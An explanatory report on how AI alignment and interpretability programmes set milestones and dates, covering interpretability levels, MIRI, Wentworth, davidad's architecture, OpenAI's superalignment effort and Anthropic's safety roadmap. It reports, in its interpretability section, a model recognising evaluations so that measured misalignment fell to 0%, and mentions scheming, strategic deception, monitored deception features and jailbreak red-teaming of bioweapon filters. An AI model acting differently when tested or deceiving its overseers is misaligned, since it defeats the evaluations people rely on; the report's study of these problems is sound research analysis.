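A PERT arrow can't represent one level speeding up another, but completion rates can. As an invented example, suppose level 1 has a completion rate of 0.2 a year, and level 4 has a rate of 0.05 a year until level 1 is finished and 0.2 afterwards. Level 4 then takes 8 years on average, compared with 10 if it couldn't start until level 1 was finished.

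The arrows might also hold for one kind of model but not the next. Researchers could probably reach level 6 quickly for small networks that read handwritten digits, but nobody knows how much of that would carry over to language models. Future models may be much larger or have a different architecture or learning algorithm. Researchers may therefore have to keep redoing the lower levels for new models while they try to reach the higher ones, as with the results in step D of the audit.

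Many interpretability methods explain one pass through a network, which produces a word or part of one. Newer models write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so their behaviour depends on thousands of passes. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter most.

### A date without steps, and steps without an order

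In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the eventual tool to an MRI scan that doctors use before and after a treatment.

The date was a target, and his forecast was later. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or by some time between 2030 and 2035. The two milestones differ, and detecting "most problems" may be easier than fully diagnosing the most advanced systems. He also worried that extremely capable AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before the tools were ready. He argued for restricting chip exports to China partly because a lead of one or two years might decide whether the tools work in time.

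Amodei's essay includes a rough measure of progress. Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. That would be about 3% at most. In 1998 the genome project had finished 6% of its sequence and still finished early, but its planners knew how long the genome was. Amodei's billion is a guess. The count also only covers step A of the audit. For step B, researchers had traced a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions. (A circuit is a group of concepts that interact to produce a piece of behaviour.)

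*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists unsolved problems in the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations, but doesn't put them in order. The paper has more than two dozen authors, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, and such a group can probably agree on a list more easily than on a network showing which problems depend on which. The list is of very little use for forecasting, though, because the total time depends heavily on the order. Thirty problems of two years each could take anywhere from two years, if they could all be worked on at once, to sixty, if each needed the one before.

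In an earlier plan, *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explained that his team at Anthropic was concentrating on superposition, in which a model packs many concepts into the same neurons, before turning to the problem of scale.

### The dispute over the goal

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards against deceptive AI. His *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) argued against that view and proposed treating interpretability as one part of a portfolio. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the *80,000 Hours* podcast that year, summarised him as thinking that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

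In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues announced that their team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. They now start from an intermediate goal on the way to AGI going well, which they call a "North Star". They then choose a proxy task, a test on today's models that should track progress towards that goal, and try the simplest methods first. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time staff work in this style.

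Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic tested for misaligned behaviour before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that represented being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

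The simple method also did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that are easier to name. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It judged them by how accurately they reconstructed the original activity with few features, and the scores improved. But nobody knew what score would be good enough, and the team felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether sparse autoencoders could make models readable. It learned more from trying the features on tasks. For instance, it had predicted that detectors built from the features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false.

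This shows that a milestone can be exactly measurable and still uninformative. Reconstruction accuracy was as easy to check as the gain of a fusion reactor, but it had no known threshold like breakeven, which fusion researchers knew was a gain of 1.

Nanda's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. It limits open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a proxy task. A reply to the team's post objected that people can almost never say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, an objection that applies to any milestone plan. The reply asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years.

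In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI giving his own opinion, defended the goal of fully understanding models. He argued that this understanding can distinguish between explanations of a model's behavior that look the same from outside, such as whether or not it is scheming. He also thought such understanding was more likely to carry over to future systems, because people who know why a method works can better predict when it will stop working.

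He also gave evidence of progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the comparison isn't exact, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 researchers explained an existing one.

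Gao hopes to reach a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and to use what he learns to build an interpretable GPT-2. He admits that fully understanding neural networks "might not even be possible", and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised.

A sceptic replying to Gao questioned whether the goal was well defined, arguing that no human can hold all the detail of an AI system in mind. If a human only has to answer one question at a time, they must still show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. And if good approximate arguments are enough, the ambitious goal begins to resemble the pragmatic one. A supporter suggested in another reply that "promising" should mean that an approach could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour.

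### How the goal changes the milestones

The two goals put different steps of the audit on the critical path.

| Step | If the goal is full understanding | If the goal is a useful tool |
|---|---|---|
| A: find the units | Needed for the whole model | Needed only if simpler methods fail |
| B: explain computations | Needed for the whole model | Not needed |
| C: build test models | Useful for checking methods | Needed first, as a proxy task |
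| D: detection carries over | Less important, because researchers could look for the aim directly | Needed, and probably the hardest step |

With the invented numbers, an audit that needs both paths takes 8.08 years on average. If the pragmatic researchers are right that B is unnecessary, only C, D and E remain, and the average falls to 7.25 years. If either path is enough and separate teams pursue both, the average falls to about 6.4 years, because the audit can start as soon as one of them finishes. This last figure assumes both paths eventually succeed and their durations are independent. It also uses the original estimate for B, which would be far too short for explaining a whole model.

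The pragmatic route depends heavily on D. As an example, Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that only catches a model thinking "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

### Where the field stands in 2026

Published evidence doesn't show that researchers have completed any of Hubinger's levels. Most of the recent progress is on level 1, and much of it comes from Anthropic studying its own models.

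In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which presents a method for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. They call the collection of these concepts the J-space. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still held normal conversations but lost its higher-order abilities. Speaking fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts mostly don't involve the J-space.

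The work has had some outside scrutiny. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, during which Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

This is a level 1 result because it explains only one part of the model. It could matter more if hidden aims can affect behaviour only through the J-space, since checking the J-space would then be a form of precursor checking. The blocking experiment is some evidence that deliberate reasoning needs the J-space. But nobody has shown that a model couldn't learn to plan outside it, especially if developers trained the model on what they found there.

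Published assessments of new models show interpretability becoming part of routine testing. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has a section on how the model's internal representations changed during training. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" interpretability as a practical tool. *Section 4b*, a set of outside notes on the Claude Mythos Preview assessment, reports that an automated system went through samples of the model's output from late in training and monitored features linked to deception, cheating and awareness of being tested. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, lists features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic used a similar procedure for Claude Opus 4.7.

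This monitoring partly addresses level 2, because it follows a model through part of its training. But it follows only concepts chosen in advance, and it doesn't explain why they appeared. It also can't show that a model has no hidden aims, since an aim might not activate any of the chosen features.

Work towards level 3 has started. Some researchers suppress an unwanted concept inside a model during training so that the model learns a different solution, but these methods fail under enough training pressure. Goodfire, an interpretability company, says it has a long-term aim of using interpretability to control what models learn.

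For level 4, Hubinger had recommended auditing games, in which one team plants a problem in a model and other teams look for it. Amodei describes one such game in which several teams found the planted problem, some with the help of interpretability tools. That result falls short of level 4, for which researchers would have to identify reliably both when a model has such a problem and when it doesn't.

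Levels 5 to 8 have no comparable results. Some assessments that developers now rely on have a weakness that interpretability was supposed to fix. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* warns that reading a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning it doesn't write down. The critique also notes that the AI systems judging Opus 4.8 came largely from its own model family, so their agreement might only reflect shared assumptions.

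Amodei's 2027 target is hard to place on the tree because the target is to reliably detect only "most" problems. Reliable detection across a whole model is at least level 4. If the problems include a model trying to avoid detection, meeting the target requires part of level 7. Hubinger thought level 7 was harder than the level at which he would start to feel confident about alignment.

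## What steps have agent-foundations and formal-guarantee programmes set out?

Hubinger's levels start from a trained model and tools for looking inside it. Agent-foundations researchers doubt that people would understand what the tools found, because nobody has a precise account of what an agent, a goal or a concept is. Formal-guarantee researchers want to prove in advance that an AI system will stay within certain limits. Both groups have published lists of the results they need, with almost no dates.

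### MIRI's six topics

The oldest of these lists comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) named three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues its goals, formally specifying good goals, and making sure the agent helps its programmers fix the mistakes they are bound to make. They split these into six topics, and MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists a supporting paper for each.

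| Topic | What researchers would have to work out |
|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent |
| Decision theory | What an ideal decision procedure is |
| Logical uncertainty | How to reason well about facts that would take too long to deduce |
| Vingean reflection | How to reason reliably about agents more intelligent than oneself |
| Corrigibility | How to build an agent that doesn't resist correction |
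| Value learning | How an agent can learn what people value |

Some of the problems inside these topics are quite precise. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that sees one bit from its environment at a time and guesses the next. He specified which environments are possible (any that a computer could generate), which are likelier in advance (the simpler ones), and how to score the predictor (by its guesses). But he assumed that the predictor sits outside its environment, while a real AI system runs on a computer that is part of the world. Soares and Fallenstein asked for the same three specifications for an agent inside its environment.

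Answering these three questions is close to a proper milestone, since anyone can see whether a paper answers them all, but it is harder to agree on whether the answers are right. Most of the agenda consists of looking for definitions, and there is no way to check that a definition is finished as there is with a proof.

The agenda compares this kind of work to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searches a tree of possible moves, the idea Poe had lacked. That was 114 years later, though hardly anyone worked on the problem for most of that time.

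Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal understanding of what problem an AI system is supposed to solve and why a particular system can be expected to solve it. They thought theorists could start on the first question at once, but that the second had to wait for practical designs. The last steps of the agenda therefore can't start until other people have nearly built the system it is meant to make safe. They thought the early work was worth doing whether such systems were ten years away or a hundred.

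Adding up durations for the six topics would not give the time needed for alignment. Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that were tractable, uncrowded, specific to alignment and too risky to delegate to AI systems. They called program verification "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but left it out because many people were already working on it. They claimed only that their topics would make later work easier, so a milestone network should show the topics as speeding up later steps rather than as prerequisites for them.

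In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI recast the agent-foundations problems as "Embedded Agency" and grouped them into four: decision theory, modelling a world that contains the agent, trusting successors and helpers, and keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. All four arise because a real agent is part of the world it acts on. Since they share this cause, progress on one should make a forecaster more optimistic about the others.

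### How MIRI changed direction

MIRI drew up a second agenda, aimed at machine-learning systems. It pursued several directions at once, partly in case some of the problems proved unsolvable. In December 2020, Soares wrote that another research push, begun in 2017, had largely failed.

By April 2024, MIRI had made public communication and policy its top priority (*April 2024 Newsletter*, 2024). It had become more pessimistic that anybody would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers.

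MIRI concluded that the research would take longer than the world had, which doesn't show that any of the six topics is a dead end. It didn't publish a duration for any of them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from slow progress in theory and how much from fast progress in AI.

### Wentworth's plan

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher outside MIRI, blamed the slow progress partly on the questions MIRI asked. In *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2021), he argued that MIRI had mostly asked how to design an AI with certain guarantees, when it should have tried to understand agents in general, including bacteria, cats and markets. For example, MIRI modelled agents that copy themselves as proof systems that prove things about their successors. Wentworth saw self-copying agents as a starting point for a model of evolution, which he could check against real organisms by letting the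 copies be slightly imperfect.

His plan was to clear up the confusions about agency, then build an AI that learns human values. He gave it a better than even chance of working before advanced AI arrived, which he expected in 10 to 15 years. A year later, he disclosed that he had privately guessed the plan itself would take about eight years, with three for the core concepts and five for turning theory into something that works in practice.

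The two figures allow a rough check on his odds. If the plan and AI each have a constant chance of arriving at any given time, the plan's chance of finishing first is the median wait for AI divided by the sum of the two medians. With a median of eight years for the plan, that gives 56% if the median for AI is 10 years and 65% if it is 15. So "better than even" was consistent with his other guesses, as long as the plan couldn't fail outright.

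The second step has since changed. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth (2023) proposes developing interpretability that works on unfamiliar models, then searching the AI's own concepts for a good aim. The last step, "Retarget the Search", is to find the part of the AI that searches for ways to reach a goal and write that aim into it. This requires trained models to contain such a part, which he treats as an assumption.

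He looks for results that many different plans would need instead of committing to one plan, reasoning that these results will probably also matter for plans nobody has thought of. This is like a criticality index calculated across possible networks instead of across runs of one network. He scored understanding natural abstractions highest. These are the concepts that many different minds would arrive at if they learned from the same world.

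That affects step A of the audit. Wentworth thinks interpretability researchers keep picking a unit that is easy to measure, such as a neuron or a direction in the model's activity, and then treating it as the natural one. If he is right, step A needs a theory of what counts as a unit before the search for units can begin, and the table's estimate of 2.5 years doesn't include time to develop that theory.

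### Two routes to a theory of abstraction

Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, describes two routes. The first starts from the world. In a box of gas, for example, collisions scramble nearly all information about individual molecules, so after a short time only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume help to predict anything. A human and an alien would therefore both end up using those three quantities. The second starts from minds. Researchers would train several networks on data from the physical world and look for structures that all of them develop.

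The first route has produced results. The Telephone Theorem shows that information which travels a long way must be approximately conserved. Natural latents, the main result of 2023 and 2024, add that such information must also be recoverable from many separate parts of the system, as the energy of a gas is from any large enough portion of it. Several problems are still open:

- why people draw nearly all technical diagrams as boxes joined by lines, and whether that format is fully general;
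- how to represent the information that natural latents identify;
- how to find high-level laws, such as the gas laws, from low-level behaviour;
- how to generate realistic low-level detail from a high-level summary.

The second route is less advanced. Wentworth lists some mathematical tools for it, including singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible solutions. He says none of them addresses the core question of how a network represents its environment.

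In 2023 he hoped the routes would meet in a "grand theorem" linking structures inside a trained system to natural abstractions outside it. That looks like step E of the audit, which depends on both paths. But he now says that progress on either route would make the other much easier, so the expected wait should be shorter than if the paths were separate and both had to finish. At least four more problems follow the theorem, including corrigibility and a theory of self-copying agents. He could name only two pieces that others could usefully do in parallel, and thought most of the rest needed a theory of abstraction first.

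### How the plan has gone

Of the four programmes, Wentworth's has the best-documented forecast, because he has reported on his plan every year. Several of his smaller forecasts had dates.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions, ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022 | By the end of 2022 this "basically didn't happen" |
| The whole plan in about eight years from 2021 | In late 2022, about on schedule, with theory ahead and practice slightly behind |
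| The field settles on shared questions and tools by about 2026 | By the end of 2024 he had largely given up on this |

In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor based on the theory. The editor did not work well, and they learned little from the failure. By the end of 2024, Wentworth put the chance of a good outcome below 50% and said they needed to be three to four times as productive to be roughly on track.

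He didn't define "on track". If it means a 50% chance of finishing before advanced AI arrives, and both events again occur at constant rates, then working at a third of the required pace gives a 25% chance and working at a quarter of it gives 20%.

A reader of the 2025 update quoted the productivity figure and objected that his progress didn't match how close he had said he was. In the reader's view, he had jumped from a few examples to a general theory and had lumped together different things, such as a particular tree and the concept of a tree. Another reader compared a formula for good concepts to a formula for a strong economy. If the comparison is right, the theory has no final milestone, so adding up the time for each step would never give a total.

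That reader also doubted the last step. They imagined trying to edit a person's brain so that the person would spend fifty years alone on an island working on one problem in number theory. The person would keep asking why they were doing it, and an edit that blocked the question would probably damage the curiosity needed to solve the problem. A third reader replied that people can easily make plans for goals they don't hold, so at least some of the machinery for planning can be redirected. The doubter accepted this for ten minutes of work but not for a lifetime. If retargeting only works briefly, the plan's last step may be impossible, and the eight-year estimate didn't account for that.

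### The Open Agency Architecture

In December 2022 David Dalrymple, who is known as davidad, proposed a different approach. People would build a formal model of the world with the help of AI systems, write down what must not happen, and let an AI act only after software had proved that its strategy respects those rules within the model. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, break the Open Agency Architecture into four steps:

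1. Understand the problem, by building the world model and the list of rules.
2. Devise a plan, by training an AI inside the model and checking its strategy.
3. Examine the result with other safety methods, such as interpretability.
4. Carry out the plan, through narrow AI systems with time limits.

People can withdraw the deployed strategy and repeat the first three steps, so the network contains a loop, which GERT allows. The proposal also states the four hypotheses it rests on, whereas most roadmaps leave their assumptions unstated.

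| Hypothesis | What has to be true | State of the evidence in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific sufficiency | A model of the world can be accurate enough for proofs to carry over to reality, and cheap enough to train an AI in | Nobody had run a simulation with the mathematics the plan calls for |
| Deontic sufficiency | A list of basic rules can prevent catastrophe without a full account of human values | Dalrymple was optimistic about a few weeks of safety; decades would be riskier |
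| Model-checking feasibility | Software can prove limits on what the trained AI will do | Provers handled about 100 neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but only simple environments |
| Time-bounded optimisation | Training can produce AI systems that stop on time | A proposal to make the reward negative after a deadline |

Dalrymple's illustration of the second hypothesis is that you can protect someone's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music.

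A more accurate model is harder to prove things about, so the third hypothesis is less likely to hold if the first does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a 70% chance of being true when considered alone. If the third has only a 40% chance given a model accurate enough for the first, the chance that both are true is 28%, not the 49% found by multiplying the two separate estimates.

Kolly and Segerie listed the plan's many "moving pieces" as a weakness. Its mathematics also relies on infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how to make decisions without assigning a probability to every possible world, by preparing for the worst case within a set of models. Kosoy said that only three people fully understood it. The plan therefore depends on another programme's results, and specialists are very scarce. Kolly and Segerie advised finding out whether anybody can run such a simulation,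 and whether one mathematical language can represent all the different kinds of scientific model, before going much further. Both questions can be studied independently of everything else, and a negative answer to either would save years.

The heavy work can't begin until AI systems are close to human level, because they are needed to write the model. Leading companies would then have to stop building larger AI models for at least a year while the work was done. This minimum wait for competitors is the closest the plan comes to giving a duration.

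### Nine projects and a public programme

In 2023 Turan, Collins and colleagues at the AI Objectives Institute, with Dalrymple as a co-author, divided the first step of the architecture into nine projects. Two were for describing the options open to a decision-maker, five for predicting consequences, one for collecting people's preferences, and one for choosing a compromise. They called each project an independent problem and wanted many groups to work in parallel.

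The second project is a fallback if the first proves too complex. The seventh, a new programming language for physical processes, is optional for the first prototype. The prototype needs something from each of the four groups, so estimates of its date are subject to merge bias.

The projects also vary greatly in difficulty. The one on choosing a compromise between two parties already had working code. In the simplest version of the project on consequences, the "world model" is a council of experts writing down what they think will happen. That could help with dividing a budget and would give a team practice at fitting the pieces together, but it would not test scientific sufficiency. Turan and colleagues also left most of the work on model checking and time limits outside the roadmap, so all nine projects could succeed with three of the four hypotheses still almost untested.

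The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) later funded a version of the idea through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began with Dalrymple as director. It covers languages and software for writing models and proofs, AI systems that can use these tools, and applications to particular systems such as electricity grids. Engineers already have most of the model needed for a proof about a grid, so early results are easier to get and check than anything in the original proposal. It is uncertain how far those results would carry over to a model of the whole world.

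### Explanations that are weaker than proofs

The Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, is looking for a formal kind of explanation that can be wrong but still supports reliable estimates, because proofs about large networks may be out of reach. An example is the argument that a coin will land heads ten times in a row about once in a thousand tries, which assumes that the tosses are independent until somebody finds a reason to think otherwise.

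The rest of the agenda depends on this notion of explanation. Researchers hope to use it to estimate the chance of a disastrous action that is too rare to show up in testing, and to detect when a model gives a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. Detecting such cases would be very close to step D of the audit, since it wouldn't require having planted the right examples.

This agenda is easier to test than MIRI's list of definitions. A team can take a small network, estimate its average output from an explanation of how it works, and compare the estimate with the average from running the network millions of times. If the estimate is less accurate than one from a modest amount of sampling, the explanation has failed. But success on small networks would not show how long it will take to extend the method to large ones, or whether anyone can find explanations at that size.

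### Why so few steps have durations

| Programme | What outsiders can check | What most of the work waits for | Odds or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agenda | Proofs, and whether a definition covers the stated questions | The right definitions, then practical AI designs | None |
| Wentworth's plan | Whether tools built on the theory work on simulations and images | A theory of abstraction | About eight years; odds above 50% in 2021, below 50% in 2024 |
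| Open Agency Architecture | Each hypothesis on a small scale | One language for many sciences, then near-human AI | A pause of at least a year |
| Explanation research | Estimates, against sampling | A formal notion of explanation | – |

In three of the four programmes, the first important step is to find a concept, which makes it hard to follow the usual advice to write a testable milestone. A good part of the work on a theory of abstraction, for example, is done once somebody can state exactly what the theory must prove. Wentworth says he doesn't know what the next result will look like. A planner can still estimate how likely that step is to be finished in a given year, but not the longest it could take.

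Wentworth's experience also fits Soares's view that theory is the serial part. He wrote in 2022 that running an experiment and studying the results took him between a few days and a couple of weeks, while developing the theory took far longer, so he spent most of his time waiting for theory. By contrast, a funder could already put dates on most of the nine projects, because their designers picked the parts of the architecture that current methods can reach.

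Wentworth said in 2021, and again in 2023, that the arrival time of AI hardly affects his choices until it is 18 to 24 months away. At that point he would stop working on theory and assemble whatever he could from what he already understood. He expected this engineering work to take less than a year, and raised the figure to 18 to 24 months to allow for the planning fallacy, safety margins and some repetition. He needs no end date for the theory itself, because he thinks partial progress is worth more than anything else he could do with the time.

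MIRI's change of direction is a reason to doubt that this holds for everyone. An institution has to decide whether to keep funding the research, which requires some view, stated or not, of how long the research will take.

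## What happened when AI laboratories put dates on safety goals?

Agent-foundations researchers mostly avoided dates, but two AI companies have published them. In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. It disbanded the team in charge ten months later. Anthropic has kept a public roadmap of dated safety goals since February 2026. By October it had declared complete every goal that had come due except the one on alignment, which it retired without setting a new date.

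### Four years to align superintelligence

OpenAI believed that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that existing training methods would fail on it, because they rely on people being able to judge what the AI does. The plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. Getting that first researcher right had three parts:

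1. Develop a training method that scales. AI systems would help people evaluate tasks that are too hard for people alone, and the team would study how models carry what they learn over to tasks nobody can supervise.
2. Validate the trained model, by automating the search for bad behaviour and for problems in the model's internals.
3. Stress-test the whole process, by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the team's techniques catch the worst kinds of misalignment.

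The third part is close to steps C and D of the invented audit. The announcement set a date for the whole plan but gave no durations for its parts, so outsiders had nothing to check before July 2027.

OpenAI wrote in a footnote that solving the alignment problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. This test is demanding because most of that community works outside OpenAI, but it is also vague because the community disagrees about what would count as a solution.

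### Twenty per cent of what, and when?

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over the four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within days of each other, and the company reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to the promised share. He wrote that it had to draw on the company's ordinary quarterly budget and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. His half-dozen sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Leike had complained publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

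One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker found that the team received around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If the bulk was due in the fourth year, that was on schedule, and nobody could have shown before then that OpenAI was breaking its promise. A promise of resources therefore needs intermediate dates as much as a research result does.

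The episode is poor evidence about whether four years was a reasonable estimate because, as with the 1976 fusion plan, the funding the estimate depended on fell through early. The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that a lack of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organization instead of keeping them in a separate team. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to that, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI had expected many teams to contribute, so work on the goal could in principle have continued without the original team. But Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive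 and president, responded to Leike by emphasizing tests of models under development, which is different from preparing for superintelligence.

### An automated researcher by March 2028

In October 2025 Altman announced two new target dates for OpenAI, September 2026 for an automated AI research intern and March 2028 for a true automated AI researcher. "We may totally fail at this goal", he added, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gave the same dates, and The Information called them a "very specific prediction". The dates therefore circulated both as a prediction and as a target that OpenAI might miss, which are different claims.

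On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no required success rate, so a system that finished such tasks one time in five would fit it as well as one that nearly always did.

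The supporting evidence is mixed. Agents' success rates on tasks researchers gave them, as judged by an automated classifier, generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to intervene at least once. The definition allows for intervention, since an intern works under direction, but those tasks are also shorter than "a few days". OpenAI also reported that its research staff used 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

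The second goal may be even harder to grade. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying that part of the goal is to "define what that means".

In 2023 OpenAI set a date for aligning superintelligence, but not for building the automated researcher it planned to use. In the 2026 post, only the researcher has a date. OpenAI expects that an automated researcher could also work on alignment, but it admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It also wrote that it can't assume safety work will keep pace.

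### Anthropic's roadmap, goal by goal

Anthropic publishes its dated safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 24 February 2026 and requires the company to maintain the roadmap. Anthropic says the goals are "not hard commitments", but it will openly grade its progress against them. It may change them, though it promised to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it.

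Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of the company's closed goals, so outsiders can check the grades against it. Anthropic had closed seven goals by 19 October 2026.

| Goal | First target date | Stated confidence | Changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | None | Done by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | None | Done on 29 March; no dated follow-up |
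| First moonshot, phase 1: list what extreme security would need | 15 May 2026 | None given | Moved to 30 September | Declared "broadly achieved" |
| Second moonshot: a prototype that ties outputs to one set of model weights | 30 September 2026 | None given | Renamed, with a broader approach | Declared achieved in full |
| Publish ambitious policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | None given | None significant | Declared met by 8 July |
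| Uphold Claude's Constitution (the alignment goal) | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Update rule reworded in July | Retired; no dated replacement |
| Build internal red-teaming that matches the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | None | Done on 6 October 2026 |

Three more goals from February remain open. Automated investigation of attacks and comprehensive monitoring of internal AI development are due on 1 January 2027, and broad security improvements are due on 1 July 2027. In October, Anthropic (2026) widened the security goal to cover the physical security of its data centres.

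### The goal that slipped and the goal that finished early

The first moonshot is a small mock-up of how Anthropic's key work would run under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. Phase 1 was an inventory of the components, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Ten days before it was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months because it wanted to use the same resources to tighten security broadly. It also said it had become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

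In October Anthropic reported that it had made the inventory, built prototype environments and begun testing how much they slowed work down. It planned to deploy isolated systems soon, so the earlier scepticism had not lasted. But it had not focused on the physical controls, "in favor of other work". This omission counts against Anthropic only if it is graded on the description of the whole project, which included those controls. Phase 1 required only the inventory and the analysis, and by that standard Anthropic did more than it had promised, but four and a half months late.

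The goal for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, has a clearer result. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. It wanted an internal red-teaming method at least as good as all the bounty participants combined, but was only moderately confident of developing one because this was a research problem.

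Anthropic compared its automated system with the bounties it had run from April to September, using eight questions and three generations of the filters that block requests about biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other. It took one to two days, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic made the comparison itself and hasn't yet published the details, but the human submissions gave it an external benchmark. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, but the reported comparison covers only biological ones.

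### What happened to the alignment goal

The alignment goal is the closest one to the invented audit. Claude's Constitution is the document in which Anthropic describes the character and principles it wants its Claude models to have. In February Anthropic undertook to do four things by 1 October:

- keep the public version of the Constitution up to date;
- check a representative sample of training data and rewards against it;
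- assess its models' alignment with both behavioural tests and interpretability;
- test its arguments for alignment thoroughly, probably by running the assessments on models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

The laboratory reported in October that the Constitution was current and that all its recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, included evidence from interpretability. It had only moderate confidence in the interpretability part. It had tested its alignment arguments, but "not as extensively" as it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and a recent repeat found nothing either.

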